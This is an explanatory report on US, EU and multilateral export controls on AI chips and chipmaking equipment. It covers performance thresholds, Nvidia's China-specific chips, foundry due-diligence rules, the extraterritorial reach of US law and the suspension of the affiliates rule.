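# Export controls on advanced semiconductors and the security of critical hardware supply chains

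## What chip export controls are and what they are meant to secure

An export control is a law that requires government permission before listed goods, software or technology leave a country or change hands abroad. Chip export controls cover the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models and the machines that make those processors. Since October 2022 the United States has built the most extensive set, mainly to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain. Japan and the European Union have added their own controls, and China restricts exports of several raw materials that chipmakers need.

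AI chips are dual-use items, meaning they have both civil and military uses. The same processor can sort medical scans or run a weapons simulation, and nothing in the hardware separates the two. Governments therefore write control lists. Each entry has a code and a set of technical limits, and an exporter whose product falls within the limits must apply for a licence. The licensing authority can grant it, attach conditions or refuse. Most of this trade goes ahead. EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of all goods the Union sold abroad, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). Unlike trade sanctions, which single out a country, a control list generally applies to every destination, as Global Sanctions' *Export controls* explains. Licences are still much easier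 to get for some destinations than for others.

### One server and its resale

Suppose a company in Germany buys a server that holds eight AI chips. An American firm designed the chips and a Taiwanese factory made them. A year later the company wants to sell the server.

The purchase itself needs no US licence if the buyer is what it appears to be. If the buyer's parent company is in China, a licence is required, even though the server never goes there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most US export controls, confirmed in May 2026 guidance that the licence requirement depends on where the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is located (BIS, 2026).

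Whether a resale needs a licence depends on the next buyer. A sale to a firm in France is not an export under EU law, since the server stays inside the Union, and only certain particularly sensitive items need permission to move between member states. US law still counts the shipment as a re-export, meaning the transfer of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, but BIS does not require a licence for France.

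The German seller would need a US licence to sell AI chips to a buyer in Malaysia, unless the buyer has US headquarters and qualifies for an exclusion. This requirement has applied since 19 November 2026 and also covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The seller would also need an EU authorisation if the EU list covers the chips.

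If the buyer is in China, the German company will almost certainly be refused a license, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews such a re-export under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials start from refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to ship Nvidia's H200 chip from the United States to China, but the same chip resold from Europe remains under the presumption of denial.

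Calling the product a used server instead of a set of chips does not avoid the controls either. The general notes to the EU list, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), cover used goods as well as new ones. They also warn against exporting controlled components inside an uncontrolled product when those components are its "principal element" and a buyer could feasibly remove them or use them for something else. Officials weigh quantity, value and technical know-how to decide what the principal element is. Processors make up most of the price of an AI server, so they would clearly qualify.

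### The route a chip takes

Before the chips in that server were made, engineers laid out their billions of transistors with electronic design automation software. Three suppliers dominate the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business run from Oregon. Most chip designers don't own factories. Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company, AMD competes with it directly, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. All four are American, and Huawei is the leading designer in China.

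Making a chip from the design file takes a long sequence of machines. The hardest to replace is the lithography scanner, which uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip.

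These machines are used in foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading AI chips produced outside China. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States trail well behind it. The main Chinese foundry is SMIC.

A processor also needs data delivered fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips beside the processor, provides this. It comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging joins processor and memory on a common base. TSMC does much of this work, and ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States do some of the rest. Server makers then add boards, cooling and networking. Many of the largest are Taiwanese, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, and they compete with Dell and Supermicro in the United States. The finished machines go to data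 centres, whose biggest operators outside China are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Export controls on advanced chips are possible because the supply chain is concentrated. Only one company sells EUV scanners, so the licensing office in The Hague can block a sale and leave the customer with no other supplier. If twenty companies in ten countries sold them, the customer could buy from another. Concentration also lets the United States restrict some goods made abroad. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American software and tools, and the foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to foreign goods that depend on them.

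But no single government controls every chokepoint in the supply chain. The United States needs the Netherlands and Japan to help restrict chipmaking tools, and Japan adopted controls on chipmaking items in May 2023. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that Washington must rally its partners if it wants to keep such equipment from China. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, but many traders can briefly own a server and pass it on. Diversion (moving an item to a buyer or country that the licence or the law does not allow) is therefore mostly a problem in the last steps of the chain. BIS gave diversion as its reason for adding Malaysia and the other four countries.

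### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its deadlock

Before 2022, governments mostly decided together what to control. Four groups of states still agree on common lists: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and most other dual-use items. Chips fall under the Wassenaar list, which has no legal force of its own, so each member has to write the agreed entries into its own law.

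The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western states kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. COCOM's 17 members began talks on a successor in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia, once a target of COCOM, is a member of Wassenaar. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participating states, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and every EU country except Cyprus. The non-members include China, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made.

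Wassenaar decides by consensus, so one member can block any addition to its control list. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cites reports that Russia had used this power against important controls on emerging technologies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2025 review, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, states that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the list and that a growing number of states then adopted the proposed controls on their own. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), Russia values its seat partly for the veto and would not vote for its own removal, so the other members cannot expel it.

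The regime still functions to a limited extent. In 2025 its members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed controls on some temperature sensors. The chair's account of these changes contains nothing on AI chips.

Several European governments began with national control lists, adopted in the first half of 2023. EU law lets member states apply a control that another member state has published. The Commission's white paper warned that this could leave a patchwork, with an item controlled in one member state but freely exportable from another. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission may amend the EU list only in line with international commitments of this kind, so this wording allowed it to add items that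 Russia had kept off the Wassenaar list. The new entries, known as the 500-series, include some advanced computing chips. The University of Liège's research unit ESU, in *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025), describes the update as covering risks on which the regimes could not agree unanimously but which EU states endorsed.

The veto explains these European lists better than it explains the American rules. Wassenaar entries apply to a type of product, regardless of the customer. The US controls single out China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and the other 41 states seem unlikely to agree to that by consensus, even without Russia.

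### Denial, integrity and availability

"Supply chain security" can mean at least three things, and a policy that serves one of them may do nothing for the others.

Denial means keeping hardware from adversaries. The US rule of November 2026 is a clear case. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the stated purpose is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general.)

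Integrity means keeping hardware free of tampering and flaws. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a design flaw in most Intel processors then in use that let one program read memory belonging to others. Export licensing would not have caught it. Customs papers also would not reveal that someone had altered a server's firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the machine. The US rule of January 2026 requires an independent laboratory to test chips before they leave for China, but the lab tests whether their performance matches the licence application, and it may test only a sample from each batch. The test helps enforce the limit on what China may buy but does not assure the customer that the chips are free of tampering or flaws.

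Availability means keeping hardware in supply. In July 2023 China placed controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, which left factories that rely on Chinese supply dependent on decisions in Beijing. In November 2025 China agreed to issue general licences for these metals to US end users and their suppliers. This was part of a bargain in which Washington suspended an expansion of its own controls for a year, as described in Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

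Export controls are designed to deny goods to certain buyers. A licensing office reviews goods leaving the country, but it does not routinely check what comes in, whether products are sound, or whether domestic hospitals and power companies can get the parts they ordered. The January 2026 rule is a partial exception. An exporter who wants to sell H200-class chips to China must certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to US customers. These conditions protect availability only for American buyers, so they do not help a German hospital waiting for the same chip. The purpose of the laws does not settle how far the controls help or harm hardware integrity and availability, especially for countries that did not write them.

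### Timeline

- 7 October 2022, US: BIS issues its first broad controls on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment.
- 17 October 2023, US: BIS tightens them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- 5 December 2024, US: BIS publishes *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which extends its reach over goods made abroad.
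- 15 January 2025, US: BIS publishes *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that also covers some model weights, the trained numerical values inside an AI model.
- May 2025, US: BIS announces that it will not enforce that framework.
- 15 November 2025, EU: the first 500-series entries take effect.
- 15 January 2026, US: BIS opens case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips from the United States to China.
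- 19 November 2026, US: BIS introduces licences for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and formally withdraws most of the January 2025 framework.
- 20 November 2026, EU: a new control list takes effect, with more chips and chipmaking equipment in the 500-series, as the software company AEB reports in *Check your material master* (2026).

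## Which chips and chipmaking tools are controlled

Whether an AI chip needs a US licence depends mostly on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast the chip does arithmetic, and performance density measures that speed per square millimetre of silicon. An exporter can work out both from the chip's data sheet and size, then compare them with the limits in 3A090, the entry for advanced chips on the US control list.

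### The two formulas

Nearly all the work in an AI model is one operation repeated: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate. The January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the numbers, summed over all processing units on the chip

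The factor of 2 is there because data sheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice the exporter multiplies the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. A chip reaches the main limit of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Most AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the choice of format makes little difference. If the results do differ between formats, the highest one counts.

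The legal measure counts only a chip's speed on dense matrices, which are tables of numbers in which the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, for "sparse" matrices, in which the chip skips half the entries. By the legal measure, Nvidia's H200 is a little under seven times as fast as the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. The figures in TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) imply a 13-fold gap because they compare the H200's sparse speed, 3,958 trillion operations a second, with the H20's dense speed, 296 trillion.

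Performance density is TPP divided by "applicable die area". That area covers every logic die in the package with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all leading chips. Without a density limit, a buyer could combine several small uncontrolled chips to match the computing power of one controlled chip.

Entry 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more. Entry 3A090.b covers a band below that:

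- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing lets exporters ship data-centre chips in the lower band, 3A090.b, after notifying BIS, but not those in 3A090.a. Both entries exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is under 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded that limit, with a TPP of about 5,285, so the company sold a slower version in China.

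The table shows how the limits apply to four Nvidia data-centre chips. The speeds are Nvidia's dense 8-bit figures, and the B200's die area is an estimate.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Both limits in 3A090.a |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Both limits in 3A090.a |
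| H20 (2023) | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | Both limits in 3A090.a |

The A100 clears both limits by only a few per cent, so it looks like the chip that officials had in mind when they chose the numbers. The B200 exceeds the TPP limit seven and a half times over. (The EU list uses the same measure but starts at 6,000.)

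### The A800, the H800 and the H20

The first US limits used a different second test, and Nvidia got round it within weeks. In August 2022 the US government told the company to stop selling the A100 and H100 to China. Gamers Nexus dates the notice to 26 August and puts the sales at risk that quarter at up to $400 million. The published rule followed in October and covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data exchange test was sensible because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep swapping results.

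Nvidia's A800 was an A100 with its link's transfer speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and its H800 was an H100 with that speed cut from 900 to 400. Both kept their full speed on AI arithmetic, and Nvidia could sell both to China without a licence.

Programmers can partly make up for a slower link by having the chips exchange one set of results while they compute the next, or by dividing the model so that less data has to move. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training. In October 2023 it dropped what the National Law Review calls the "interconnect bandwidth" test, so that arithmetic speed alone could make a chip subject to controls. The A800 and H800 then needed licences, because their TPP matched that of the chips they replaced. Companies had also complained that only a small group of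 specialists could follow the 2022 rule, and BIS said that one aim of the rewrite was to simplify the calculations.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around the new limits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to resume H20 sales in China* dates its announcement to late 2023. The H20 uses the H100's die with most of the arithmetic capacity switched off, which leaves a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit. Its density also had to stay under 3.2, and the large die helped because switched-off silicon still counts as area. If Nvidia had built a chip with the same TPP on less than 740 square millimetres, 3A090.b would have covered it. The rules no longer limited transfer speed, so the H20 kept the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. Its memory is also slightly faster than the standard H100's.

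On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China and the other arms-embargoed countries. The chip still reached none of the thresholds in 3A090, but BIS can impose a licence requirement by writing to a company about a particular product, much as the government had done in August 2022. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, officials cited the H20's memory bandwidth, its links to other chips and its potential use in supercomputers. AMD's MI308 came under the same restriction (Fortune, 2025).

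Under a separate end-use control, the Bureau of Industry and Security has since 2022 required licences for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China, even where the chip itself is below the limits. US rules define a supercomputer by its total speed within a given volume, and roughly 4,500 H20s packed closely enough would qualify. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, warned of pending exports of more than 1.3 million H20s to companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and argued that many would probably end up in such machines. It also said that Tencent had already installed some in a facility used to train a large model. IFP considers a breach of the control very likely but does not claim to have established one.

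A letter takes effect faster than a new rule, but other companies cannot read it to find out what restrictions apply to them. A letter is also easy to reverse. By July 2025 the US government had promised Nvidia licences for the H20.

### Whether memory bandwidth should count

The H20 exposed a weakness in TPP, which does not account for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read data from its memory. Bandwidth determines much of the cost of running a finished model (inference), because the chip has to read the model's weights and multiply by them to produce each token (a word or part of one).

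A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read all the weights about 57 times a second, which limits it to about 57 tokens a second for a single user. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 48. The H20 is therefore faster for this job, even though it has 15% of the H100's TPP.

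Serving many users at once changes the result, because the chip can read the weights once and apply them to every request in the batch. Each user adds two operations per weight. On these figures, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. A busy data centre would therefore get far more output from the H100, up to nearly seven times as much with large enough batches. Long conversations reduce this advantage, because the chip must also read a separate stored record for each one.

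The case for counting bandwidth is strongest for long exchanges with few users per chip. It also applies to some extent to training, since developers now have models generate many trial answers and learn from the results. The case against is that processing long prompts and training a model from scratch depend mostly on arithmetic, which TPP already measures. A bandwidth limit would also cover some chips that do both tasks poorly. The calculations above support separate limits on arithmetic and bandwidth, since a chip with plenty of one and little of the other can still be very useful.

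Reuters' *Nvidia to launch cheaper AI chip for China* (May 2025) described new US export rules that limited the memory bandwidth of AI processors. Under the January 2026 policy on H200-class exports, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The law firm Pillsbury explains total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between the processor and its memory chips, and names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the most powerful chips that qualify.

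This affects how officials treat an application, but not whether the chip needs a licence, because 3A090 still sets no bandwidth limit for processors. A company could design another chip with modest computing power and very fast memory, and officials could stop the sale only by sending a letter.

### Memory and servers

Memory sold separately has its own entry, 3A090.c. BIS added it in December 2024 to make it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI processors, which need high-bandwidth memory as much as Nvidia's do. The entry covers memory whose "bandwidth density", the bandwidth of the stack or package divided by its area, is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack has a bandwidth density of roughly 7, while the memory on a gaming card is below 1. Memory above the limit is covered even if it does not meet the industry's formal HBM standard.

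Exporters need a licence to send high-bandwidth memory covered by entry 3A090.c to China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. The entry excludes memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Whether such a package is controlled depends on the limits for the processor, so 3A090.c does not cover the memory in an H20 sent to China. Huawei, one of the control's main targets, stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the restrictions took effect, according to IFP.

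Entry 4A090 covers servers and other computers, circuit boards and assemblies that contain a chip meeting the 3A090 limits, so that buyers cannot avoid the chip control by buying the chip already installed in other equipment. One such chip is enough, whatever the speed of the whole machine. Some servers are classified under other entries because of features such as encryption. In 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries, including those for encryption hardware, to apply the chip controls there too. If a chip falls outside 3A090 because it is a slower consumer product, it does not make the computer containing it subject to the chip controls.

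### Chipmaking equipment

Limits on finished chips would achieve little if Chinese foundries could make equivalents, so entry 3B001 covers chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) describes the aim as impairing the ability to produce "advanced-node integrated circuits". These include logic chips that use non-planar transistors or are made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or beyond, and flash memory with 128 layers or more.

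Lithography has the clearest limits. The controls cover scanners that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes all EUV machines. They also cover older scanners that use 193-nanometre light if those scanners can both print features of 45 nanometres or less and align one pattern on another to within 1.50 nanometres.

Under the rule, the smallest feature is 0.25 times the wavelength, divided by the numerical aperture of the lens, a measure of the range of angles over which it gathers light. The best "dry" scanners have an aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres and puts them outside the controls. Immersion scanners put water between the lens and the wafer and reach 1.35, which gives 36 nanometres. Alignment matters because a chipmaker without EUV has to build up its finest patterns in several exposures, and each must line up precisely with the last. The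 January 2025 rule extended the controls to parts, software and know-how for improving the resolution or alignment of such scanners, since a buyer might otherwise import a permitted machine and upgrade it. Exports of ASML's scanners also need permission under Dutch rules.

Other paragraphs of 3B001 are aimed at particular steps in making a chip:

- **Selective etching.** Some machines remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Foundries need this for the newest transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon.
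- **Deposition.** The entry lists equipment that lays down cobalt, tungsten, ruthenium or molybdenum in the tiny contacts and wires of advanced chips.
- **Etching through silicon.** Memory makers connect the layers of a high-bandwidth stack by boring vertical channels through each die. The listed machines cut more than 7 microns of silicon a minute, in channels at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

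Besides this list, BIS has end-use controls on equipment going to factories that make advanced chips. These depend on how the rules define an advanced chip, and BIS got one definition wrong. In December 2024 it defined advanced working memory (DRAM) as having cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, a figure taken from an industry roadmap. The roadmap had used a theoretical model, and the memory that factories actually made at that generation had larger cells, so the rule did not cover some of the plants BIS had meant to include. Six weeks later BIS raised the figure to 0.0026.

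### The foundry due diligence rule

A foundry may not know how fast a customer's finished chip will be, because customers can lie and contracts can bar the foundry from studying the design file. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die matching one it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Until then, the main guidance had been to treat more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful processor.

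The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. It works in three steps.

1. The foundry checks whether it is making a logic chip at the 16/14-nanometre generation or beyond, or with non-planar transistors. It knows this without asking anyone.
2. If so, the foundry must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The same goes for an outside packaging company that handles it, but not for later owners of the chip.
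3. The foundry or packager then has to overcome the presumption by one of three routes, or else treat the chip as controlled and get a licence wherever 3A090.a requires one.

Under the first route, BIS accepts the designer's own statement of a chip's TPP and density. It has named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Infineon, and also accepts statements from "authorised" designers. These have headquarters in Taiwan or in countries that belong to certain US-recognised groups, have no parent in an arms-embargoed country, and agree to report through the foundry every quarter. Authorised status was due to become temporary in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer must apply for full approval, and its authorised status lasts 180 days from the application.

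Under the second route, the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The A100 has 54 billion. Under the third route, one of 24 approved packaging companies can make the same statement. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the ceiling rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, though the January 2025 text gives no figure for 2028. To estimate the count, the company can multiply the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre die has 30 billion transistors.

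The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, test chips, and the shared wafers on which designers try out prototypes. It also objected that a foundry needed the packager's statement about the finished chip before it could ship the wafer, so the packager had to vouch for a product it had not yet received. This objection is fair, because a statement based on the planned design is weaker evidence than a count made on the finished package.

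In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the routes. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the change gives the government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. 이 (2026) gives the details in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean technology newspaper ETNews. The transistor-count routes no longer apply if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of three US country groups that include China and Russia, or in one of the five countries, such as Singapore, that the same rule brought under the chip licence requirement. Those designers can use only the first route. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces that each stay under the threshold.

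Until November, if a start-up in Singapore ordered a camera chip with 5 billion transistors from Samsung, on a 12-nanometre process, Samsung could package the chip, attest to the transistor count and ship it. Now the start-up has to win approval from BIS, or Samsung has to apply for a licence to send the chips to Singapore. The start-up cannot be "authorised" under the January 2025 definitions either, because Singapore is not in the qualifying country groups. A Chinese-owned designer cannot seek approval at all, so a licence application is the only option. 이 notes that smaller designers were the main users of the routes that are now closed, and that six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean, including Samsung.

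## Whom the US rules bind outside the United States

Samsung, a South Korean company, has to follow US rules about who can order a chip, and so does a chip designer in Singapore that may never have dealt with an American firm. US jurisdiction over them comes from the goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, a product can be "subject to the EAR" wherever it is and whoever owns it. The seller of such a product has to check whether the sale needs a licence, which depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the use.

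### American soil, origin and parts

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* first lists everything in the United States as subject to the EAR, including goods that only pass through. If Samsung flies memory chips from Seoul to Brazil and the cargo changes planes in Alaska, US rules apply to the onward flight. The rules also treat an American firm as exporting to China if it shows controlled chip technology to a visiting engineer from China, even if the engineer never leaves California.

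US-made goods stay subject to the EAR after export, however often they change hands. If SK Hynix wants to sell a fifteen-year-old etching machine that Lam Research built in the United States, it must check the US rules first. It must do so even if the buyer is another factory in South Korea, because the EAR also cover an "in-country transfer", a change of user or use within one foreign country.

Foreign products can come under US jurisdiction because of their American parts. Under the de minimis rule, BIS ignores controlled US content worth up to 25% of the product's value for most destinations, and up to 10% for a few, such as Iran and Cuba. Parts count as controlled if they would need a licence to be shipped to that destination on their own. For example, a German company might sell an inspection machine for €1 million, with €200,000 of American parts that would need a licence for either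 China or Iran. Controlled content would then be 20% of the machine's value, so the machine would normally be outside the EAR if it went to China and subject to them if it went to Iran.

For some goods the minimum is zero. A single American chip of a listed type can bring certain advanced chipmaking machines under the EAR if they are bound for China, whatever the rest of the machine cost. (The November 2026 rule also removes the minimum for AI chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.)

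### The foreign direct product rule

An AI processor from TSMC's factories in Taiwan may contain no American parts at all. The foreign direct product rule covers it because of the way TSMC made it. The version for advanced computing, section 734.9(h) of the EAR, has three tests:

1. **The product.** It must be a chip, server or related item that meets the limits in 3A090 or 4A090, or falls under one of the ".z" paragraphs.
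2. **The method.** Either the product comes directly from listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or it comes from a plant where a "major component" does. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one American inspection machine can be enough.
3. **The destination.** Any location in the world qualifies.

The 2022 version of the rule applied to chips bound for China. BIS extended the rule worldwide in January 2025, as part of the framework that it later declined to enforce. When BIS withdrew most of that framework in November 2026, it kept the worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster treats as a major development. A seller of covered chips must therefore consider US law even for a sale from Taiwan to Germany, although the sale may not need a licence.

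BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes exceeding the limits without US technology, software and tools as "extremely challenging". If this is right, the rule applies to nearly every AI chip above the limits, including those SMIC makes for Huawei on imported American equipment. It can also cover a Chinese company's own design for such a chip if its engineers used American software and want a foundry to make the chip.

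BIS went further with chipmaking machines in December 2024. A listed machine bound for China is subject to the EAR if it contains even one chip from a plant that uses American tools. Nearly all chips come from such plants, so a South Korean toolmaker that buys no American parts could still need a US licence to ship to Shanghai. BIS exempts shipments of these machines from more than 30 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany.

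### Americans who work abroad

US rules also bind "US persons" abroad, including citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under US law. They need a licence for certain work even if no American product is involved. These controls originally concerned weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence. In October 2022 BIS extended them to the production of advanced chips in China, a change described in BakerHostetler's *Expanded Export Controls on Doing Business with China* (2022). Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

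BIS later exempted Americans who work for companies headquartered in allied countries, so an American engineer at ASML is much less exposed to the control than one at SMIC. BIS widened other parts of the control in December 2024, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

### The Entity List and the headquarters test

The sale of a product subject to the EAR may need a licence because of who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and individuals that the US government considers a threat to its national security or foreign policy. BIS can add names without public consultation. Sellers generally need a licence to supply a listed company with anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that they could send to an unlisted company in the same country without one.

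Some entries carry a footnote, which triggers a broader foreign direct product rule. BIS developed this method against Huawei and in 2022 applied it to other Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing, as described in the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. For these organisations, the rule also covers chips below the 3A090 limits. For example, a simple controller chip that TSMC makes with American tools is subject to the EAR if a footnoted company is the buyer, the middleman or the final user.

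The headquarters test, which BIS introduced in November 2023, covers only advanced computing items. It applies to every company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, whether or not the company is on a list.

The guidance of May 2026 ended a year of doubt about the test. BIS had moved the test into the January 2025 framework, and when it decided not to enforce the framework, some exporters were unsure whether the test still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the test had applied throughout because it was older than the framework. A company that had sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary abroad in the meantime might have broken the law, and Crowell & Moring advise such companies to consider disclosing the sales voluntarily. BIS allowed genuine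 data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had, until further notice.

### The 50 percent affiliates rule

BIS traditionally treated a listed company's subsidiary as "legally distinct", so Entity List restrictions on the parent did not automatically apply to it. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and buy through it, at least until BIS noticed.

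On 29 September 2025 BIS closed the gap with immediate effect. Under the affiliates rule, any foreign company became subject to Entity List restrictions if listed companies owned at least 50% of it. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) sets out the ownership test. Listed companies' stakes are added together, so a joint venture in Vietnam is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%. Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a second company, which owns 50% of a third, the third is covered, although the listed company's economic share in it is only 30%. Where owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

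The rule made evasion harder, but it also meant exporters could no longer rely on a list of names. They had to find out who owned each customer, and who owned those owners, in countries where company registers may be incomplete or closed.

The rule expanding end-user controls to affiliates was in force for six weeks. After President Trump and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, the White House announced on 1 November that it would suspend the rule as part of the deal that also eased China's controls on gallium and germanium. The suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was due to end on 9 November 2026. Just before it ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China responded with a two-month extension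 from 10 November.

As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is suspended but not repealed, and it will return after 10 January unless BIS acts again. So an exporter signing a contract now for delivery in February still has to investigate the buyer's ownership.

The suspension does not affect the headquarters test. A Chinese company's subsidiary still needs a licence for AI chips, even if no company in its corporate group is on the Entity List.

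### A German operator sells its servers

If a German data-centre operator buys Nvidia H100 servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan, the servers are subject to the EAR because TSMC used American tools to make the processors. Germany is not a restricted destination, so the manufacturer does not need a US licence to ship them unless the operator has a Chinese parent or plans to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The manufacturer must also comply with Taiwan's own export law.

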